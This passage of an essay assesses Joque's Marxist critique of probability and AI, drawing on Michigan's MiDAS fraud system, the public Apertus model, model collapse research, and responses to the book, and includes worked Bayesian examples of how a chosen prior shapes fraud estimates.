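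State misuse is harder to deal with. MiDAS belonged to a public agency, and giving that agency more data under the same rules could have produced more false accusations. Common use would therefore need limits on what officials may do with pooled data and a way for people to challenge the results.

The success of companies that trained AI on the open web is evidence both for and against Joque. Schneiß points to OpenAI, which trained its language models on text from across the internet. Its success supports Joque's view that broad, accessible data are especially valuable, but it also shows that private competitors can draw on a common pool of data without contributing their own data or models. This can last only if the pool stays open, and Reddit, for example, has sold Google access to its users' posts since 2024.

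### A publicly built language model

Switzerland has tried another way of using the same resource. In September 2025, two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released a language model called Apertus. They published its weights (the numbers a model learns in training), its training code and the methods for rebuilding its data set. The license lets anyone use Apertus, including for profit.

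The larger of its two versions has 70 billion weights. The developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, from public sources in more than 1,000 languages. They left out websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to crawl them, including older copies of those sites.

Apertus learns by predicting the next token, as commercial language models do, but its developers changed the objective slightly. Their "Goldfish" loss ignores some tokens when it scores the model's predictions, which makes the model much less likely to memorize long passages and repeat them word for word. Public developers built some protection for writers into the calculation without needing a new theory of probability.

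When Apertus was released, its developers reported that it came close to the best fully open models, those whose data and code are also public. It was well behind the leading commercial models, which companies had trained with far more computing power and have since improved greatly. Public ownership made Apertus easier to inspect and reuse, but it didn't make up for that difference in resources or open up any company's private data. The developers could use only data that was already public, and they had less of it because they respected the wishes of website owners.

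### Joque's forecast of data pollution

Joque also expected private AI companies to spoil their own supply of data. He told Baroncelli that language models were flooding the internet with text that later models would be trained on, and that there was a "distinct risk" the systems would get worse, as Google's search results had. He compared this "data pollution" to capitalism's damage to the physical environment, and added that a company may find it easier to poison a rival's data than to improve its own. He probably said this in 2023, when the first studies of the problem were appearing.

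The mechanism he had in mind is real and is now known as model collapse. Suppose that one text in 100 contains a rare word, and a model that has learned this rate writes 100 new texts. The chance that none of them contains the word is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the word is missing and the next model learns only from those texts, it cannot recover the word, and each further generation may lose more. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a series of language models largely on their predecessors' output and found that quality declined in this way.

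The result depends on discarding the original texts. A model that also keeps the first 100 still has an example of the rare word. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models avoided collapse when researchers added machine-made data to the human data instead of replacing it. Developers can also select what they add, for instance by keeping a piece of machine-written code only if it passes its tests.

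Joque's forecast that the models would get worse was wrong. Villarreal (2026) points out in *Marxism in the Age of AI*, published in October, that AI had by then solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and broken into real computer systems, neither of which it could do a year earlier. Joque may still be right that cheap machine-made text lowers the quality of the web for human readers. If so, an archive of older human writing becomes more valuable, and its owner has another reason to keep it closed.

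Villarreal is also a Marxist, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson from AI. He criticizes left-wing writers for dismissing it as a marketing trick, and quotes a 2025 editorial in the magazine *n+1* that expected progress to stall. He accepts that there is a financial bubble, and that many of the mathematical results came from applying known techniques in new places. But he thinks current methods are on track to produce machines as broadly capable as people, and he stands by his 2023 guess that this will happen by 2040. He expects this to start a new phase of class struggle.

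If Villarreal is right, socialists cannot count on private AI to get worse on its own. Their case for common ownership would have to hold even if companies' systems keep improving, and it would rest on who controls those systems and who benefits from them.

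## What Joque and his readers would build, and who would control it

Joque does not think a change of control would be enough. In lines Muldoon quotes from the book, Joque writes that seizing the means of production is "both a political and metaphysical task". By "metaphysical" he means the abstractions, such as value and probability, through which people run their material lives. Socialists who change the owners but leave these abstractions unchanged will "only reproduce the logic we hope to escape". They must also "fundamentally reconceptualize what we are computing and why".

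A hypothetical freight company can send a load by truck, which costs $900 and emits 1.2 tons of carbon dioxide, or by rail, which costs $1,000 and emits 0.3 tons. Software set to minimize cost picks the truck. If the government buys the company and leaves the software unchanged, the load still goes by truck. It goes by rail only if somebody decides that avoiding a ton of carbon dioxide is worth more than about $111, which is the extra $100 divided by the 0.9 tons saved. MiDAS is a similar real case, since a public agency owned it from the start.

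Muldoon sees a similarity to an old explanation of why the German Revolution of 1918–19 failed, namely that socialists still clung to liberal and parliamentary ideas after the old regime fell.

Joque wants more than a new setting in the software, because pricing emissions at $111 a ton still treats a stable climate as something to buy. In passages Hines quotes in Damage, he calls for "new modalities of exchange" outside capitalism and for an end to people having to trade their work for the means to live. He doesn't show what a calculation without such trade-offs would look like. A fixed limit on the company's emissions would avoid naming a price, but whoever set it would still be deciding how much extra freight cost the limit was worth.

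### Changing the rules

Joque told Baroncelli that people have to deal with the racist, sexist and xenophobic results of particular systems and also rethink how society distributes goods and organizes labor. He told Nobbs that neither task comes first, because individual struggles and ideas of value are "mutually constitutive".

Marxists have traditionally expected a revolutionary subject, usually the working class, to carry out such a change. Joque doesn't reject the idea entirely, but he leans toward the historian Moishe Postone's view that the real subject of capitalism is capital itself. Workers have to earn money for rent and bread, even though they may feel that they choose. Joque is therefore more interested in "tinkering and playing with the social rules", so that better results follow from people's circumstances and depend less on anyone's will.

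Joque doesn't mention Michigan's ban on purely automated fraud findings, but it fits this description and means that claimants no longer have to convince anyone that computers make mistakes.

He also thinks people can use existing models for better ends, and gives the climate as an example. But he warns that there is "no guarantee" of success, since capitalism tends to absorb such projects and turn them back to capitalist ends. The freight company would face this problem if it chose rail while a competitor kept using trucks and undercut it by $100 a load. It could keep using rail only with a subsidy, loyal customers or a rule that bound its competitors too.

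### The missing road map

In their 2018 outline, Joque and Cheney-Lippold promised "a road map for resistance on the level of epistemology and metaphysics". They complained that existing forms of resistance, such as calls for individual autonomy and campaigns for encryption, reinforced what they opposed. Four years later, Joque admitted in his book that "we do not yet know what form these new objectifications could take". He told Baroncelli that he would have been more concrete "if I knew exactly what the path forward was". When Nobbs asked what would make another objectification possible, he answered, "That's a whole other book!" He does not appear to have published that book or a fuller programme since.

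Schneiß calls the promised counter-programme extremely vague, and Beer writes that the talk of new mysteries gives some flavor "without providing edges to get hold of". Joque argues in defense that nobody can plan such a change rationally. He compares it to Derrida's democracy "to come", a future that may never arrive but that people should stay open to. He also writes in the book that a revolution in thought can "only be fully ascertained and traced after the fact".

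If that is right, Joque and Cheney-Lippold should not have promised a road map. Without one, reformers cannot tell whether a change is progress or reproduces the old logic. Joque could have been more specific without predicting the future. For example, his objection to making people work in order to live points toward an unconditional income. Paying one in place of unemployment benefits would have left MiDAS with no claims to check, which is a concrete case of rethinking what we compute and why.

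Schneiß also thinks Joque overrates the technology and neglects the people who make it work, including those who produce and classify the data. He says that introducing such systems in ordinary companies, as opposed to platforms built around data, is messy and full of conflict. If so, Joque overlooks chances that employees have to resist or alter these systems. Michigan's staff took one such chance when they warned their director about MiDAS.

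### Three answers from Verso's roundtable

In March 2022 Joque's publisher published three responses to the book, by Muldoon, the political theorist Rahel Süß and the mathematician Sonia Balagopalan. None of the responses analyzes a particular system in detail, but Uber's app is a useful example for comparing what each writer would change.

In his own book, *Platform Socialism*, Muldoon proposes a mixture of workers' co-operatives, city services and state-owned companies. He takes this pluralism from earlier socialists such as G. D. H. Cole and Otto Neurath. Uber's drivers might own the app in their city, or the city might run it as a public service. The drivers or the voters would decide, probably through an elected board, what a ride costs and how the software assigns it. This is the easiest of the three proposals to picture. Drivers who owned the app would gain from high fares, however,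 so passengers would need a say as well. A co-operative that inspectors could fine would also still have a motive to evade them with software like Greyball.

In *Revolutionary Mathematics and Democratic Dreams*, Süß (2022) distrusts the phrase "democratic control". She thinks it comes from a liberal habit of treating collective problems as technical ones, and conflicts over power as disagreements that fair procedures can settle. This habit usually leads to privacy rules, codes of conduct and published source code. She wants people to organize collective power in everyday life, help decide how data are created, and take back control of infrastructure such as healthcare, education and public transportation.

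With Uber, this would move the argument to an earlier stage, when residents might ask whether the app should record drivers' movements or passengers' ratings at all, and whether the city needs more buses instead. Süß does not say which body would decide, or how it would settle a dispute between drivers who want higher fares and passengers who want lower ones. The body would need votes, records and appeals. She thinks liberals rely too much on such procedures, but claimants in Michigan got their money back through them.

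Balagopalan (2022), in *Can We Radicalize Math Education?*, would start in elementary school. Her example is a social media puzzle that asks for the value of 6÷2(1+2). Under the usual school rules, 6 ÷ 2 is 3, and 3 × 3 is 9. Someone who reads 2(1+2) as a single quantity gets 6 ÷ 6, which is 1. People disagree about how to read the symbols, and the rules for reading them were made by people. Balagopalan would teach numbers and notation openly as "powerful and convenient objectifications", so that children learn why they are useful and that people can remake them.

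She sees school mathematics today as a filter that fails most children to select a few. Children who won't follow its conventions get bad grades, which can shut them out of a decent life, much as a bad credit score can. Politicians, technocrats, employers and influential academics dominate the debate over what schools teach, and many people strongly resist change. For example, more than 1,600 people describing themselves as professionals and educators in science and technology signed a letter against California's proposed new curriculum.

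Better teaching would not change Uber's app for years. Eventually, more drivers might be able to analyze a pay formula and bargain over it. But as Joque argues about credit scores, understanding a system doesn't remove its power. Balagopalan's graduates would also need some control over the systems they had studied.

She also worried about who would control mathematics. She asked why software that can check proofs shouldn't also prove whole theorems without human guidance, and she expected market forces to influence which fields would then flourish. Who chooses the problems matters much more now than it did in 2022, because AI now solves open problems.

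### Whose beliefs go into the prior

The most detailed attempt to use statistics for different ends came in July 2025, in a special issue of the journal Computational Culture. Its introduction, *Situated Bayes* (Schindler, Klumbytė and Fuller, 2025), combines Bayesian statistics with feminist and decolonial theories of knowledge. These theories hold that people always know things from a particular position, and that those who claim a view from nowhere usually pass off a dominant group's view as universal. A Bayesian prior openly belongs to somebody, and while Joque ties this subjectivity to the market, the editors hope it can make researchers accountable for the positions they work from.

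They illustrate the idea with the ten most frequent words in the issue's nine other articles. The task is to predict how many articles a word appears in from the number of times it occurs overall. "Machine", for example, occurred 132 times, across seven articles. Ordinary regression finds the single straight line with the smallest total squared error:

articles = 4.206 + 0.016 × occurrences

The Bayesian version begins with priors for the line's starting height and slope, then uses the data to generate 16,000 plausible lines. The editors drew 500 of them on one graph. They argue that this spread undermines the authority of the single line, which makes the writers seem to have obeyed a law.

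A prior can also strongly affect a result without anyone noticing. The average Bayesian line starts at 1.065, far below the ordinary line's 4.206, mainly because of the prior. The editors reasoned only that the starting height had to be positive, but the half-normal distribution they chose also gave it less than one chance in 10,000 of being above 4.

Drawing many lines also doesn't correct an assumption they all share. Every line on the graph was straight, and a straight line has no upper limit, so it can predict more articles than there were. "Probability" occurred 331 times, in eight of the nine articles. For that count, the ordinary line predicts 9.5 articles and the average Bayesian line predicts 11. The editors concede a related assumption behind the graph itself, that everything relevant can be turned into numbers.

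The editors' most practical proposal is to treat people who know a problem from living with it as experts when choosing the prior. Statisticians already have methods for interviewing experts and turning their judgments into probabilities.

Suppose a benefits agency wants to know how often a mismatch in its wage records means fraud. Its fraud unit expects 60% and gives that estimate the weight of 20 past cases, which makes its prior Beta(12,8). Advisers who help claimants with the forms expect 10%, with the same weight, so their prior is Beta(2,18). Investigators then examine 20 mismatches and find four frauds. The fraud unit's estimate falls to 16/40, or 40%, while the advisers' rises to 6/40, or 15%. If the agency stopped benefits whenever the probability of fraud passed 20%, a claimant with a mismatch, about whom it knew nothing else, would lose her benefits under the fraud unit's prior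 but keep them under the advisers'. After 2,000 cases with 400 frauds, the estimates would be 20.4% and 19.9%.

The choice of expert therefore matters most when a system is new, and it continues to matter if the agency never investigates and so never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. The agency would still decide whom to interview and what to do with the answers. Consulting claimants about a prior lets them influence one number, which is much less than controlling the system.

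In *Visualising Bayesian Probability in the Kalahari*, Blackwell, Bidwell and colleagues tried ways for people far from the centers of AI research to express such beliefs. They worked with Ju|'hoan people around the Namibian town of Tsumkwe, whose hunting and gathering depend on judging likelihoods. Together they made cardboard discs with colored sectors and a paper clip that spins around a pen. A larger sector stands for a more likely event. Participants discussed how large to draw a sector to match their expectations, and how later observations should change it. After the pandemic interrupted the fieldwork, the team built a phone version that tallies the result of each spin. They call it only a starting point, and it has not given anyone in Tsumkwe a say over a working AI system. Three of the team wrote an article for the 2025 issue that continues the work.

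A more cautionary article in the issue, by Christopher Lawless, examines Bayesian reasoning about evidence in criminal cases, including DNA. Schindler and colleagues note that applying these methods can build in prejudice and unspoken norms. A prior that comes from experience may reflect a detective's bias as easily as a claimant's knowledge.

The media theorist Felix Stalder welcomed the issue as an extension of ideas he had first met in Joque's book. But in *Computational Culture issue ten*, a post to the nettime mailing list, Stalder (2025) argued that the threshold for acting deserves as much attention as the prior. A 20% probability may be enough for placing an advertisement, but one would hope that a hiring system requires a much higher probability. The choice depends on the loss function, and so on who bears the consequences of errors. Stalder adds that the prior loses its importance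 when computing is abundant. Strictly speaking, it loses importance when data is abundant, as the fraud example shows, but he is right that the threshold remains a political choice however much data there is.

Another subscriber, D. Schmudde, asked why a Bayesian outlook should lead to better politics than resisting AI. Stalder replied that he supports resistance in practice, for instance to the use of AI to assess welfare recipients, but he questions the ideal behind it, which is often a sovereign individual who owns her work and her data. He hopes that Bayesian methods, which give a range of answers from different starting points, suit a less individualist politics, though he doubts that using ChatGPT will help bring it about. He offers no case in which Bayesian methods have led people to think in this less individualist way.

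Schindler and colleagues cite Joque's account of Bayesian statistics and surveillance platforms as a good reason to be suspicious of their own argument. They answer that "not all enumerations are equal", and say they do not want to resolve the contradictions completely.

### Who would act, and what has to change

Muldoon mainly objects that the programme has no one to carry it out. He asks which organizations a revolutionary mathematician would work in and what strategy she would follow. He fears that a focus on how knowledge is made will draw the left away from organizing and building coalitions. He also thinks Joque moves too quickly from the loss of a single revolutionary class to the conclusion that politics based on conscious collective action is finished.

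Joque gave his best answer to Nobbs, saying that the work has to happen "both on the concrete level, and in individual or group struggles". This leaves room for organizing, but he doesn't name an organization. He could have said more by using the Michigan case, where staff, claimants, lawyers, a congressman, judges and state legislators all helped undo the damage without forming a single class or sharing a theory of probability. But they changed the rules of only one agency, and Joque doesn't explain how such efforts could add up to a different economy.

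Hines doubts that new abstractions can do anything while material conditions stay the same. People hate waking up, he writes, because they don't want to go to work, not because sleep has some mysterious power. Likewise, he thinks a better algorithm won't free people from social media if the rest of their lives still leaves them scrolling. Joque told Nobbs that "what really needs to change are the systems of political economy", so his view is closer to Hines's than Hines suggests. They disagree about whether new abstractions can help bring about that change or can only follow it.

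Hines is right about abstractions that nobody enforces. A campaign group that published a fairer credit score would need a law or its own bank before anyone could use the score to get a mortgage. But a new rule can help people before the whole economy changes, as Michigan's did once the state enforced it.

Beer suspects that a new automated system would feel much like the old one, a suspicion that would remain even if the programme succeeded. He adds that the new system could have unintended consequences. Joque has not answered him directly. The closest he comes is telling Baroncelli that what matters is "precisely what it is that's objectified" and what kind of reality results.

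That is a fair answer about outcomes. If two systems are equally opaque and impersonal, but one pays a claimant's benefit and the other stops it, that difference matters more than what they share. The answer is weaker about power, because even a generous system will get some cases wrong. A claimant it wrongly turns down will need timely notice and a person with the authority to overrule the computer, as the accused in Michigan did.
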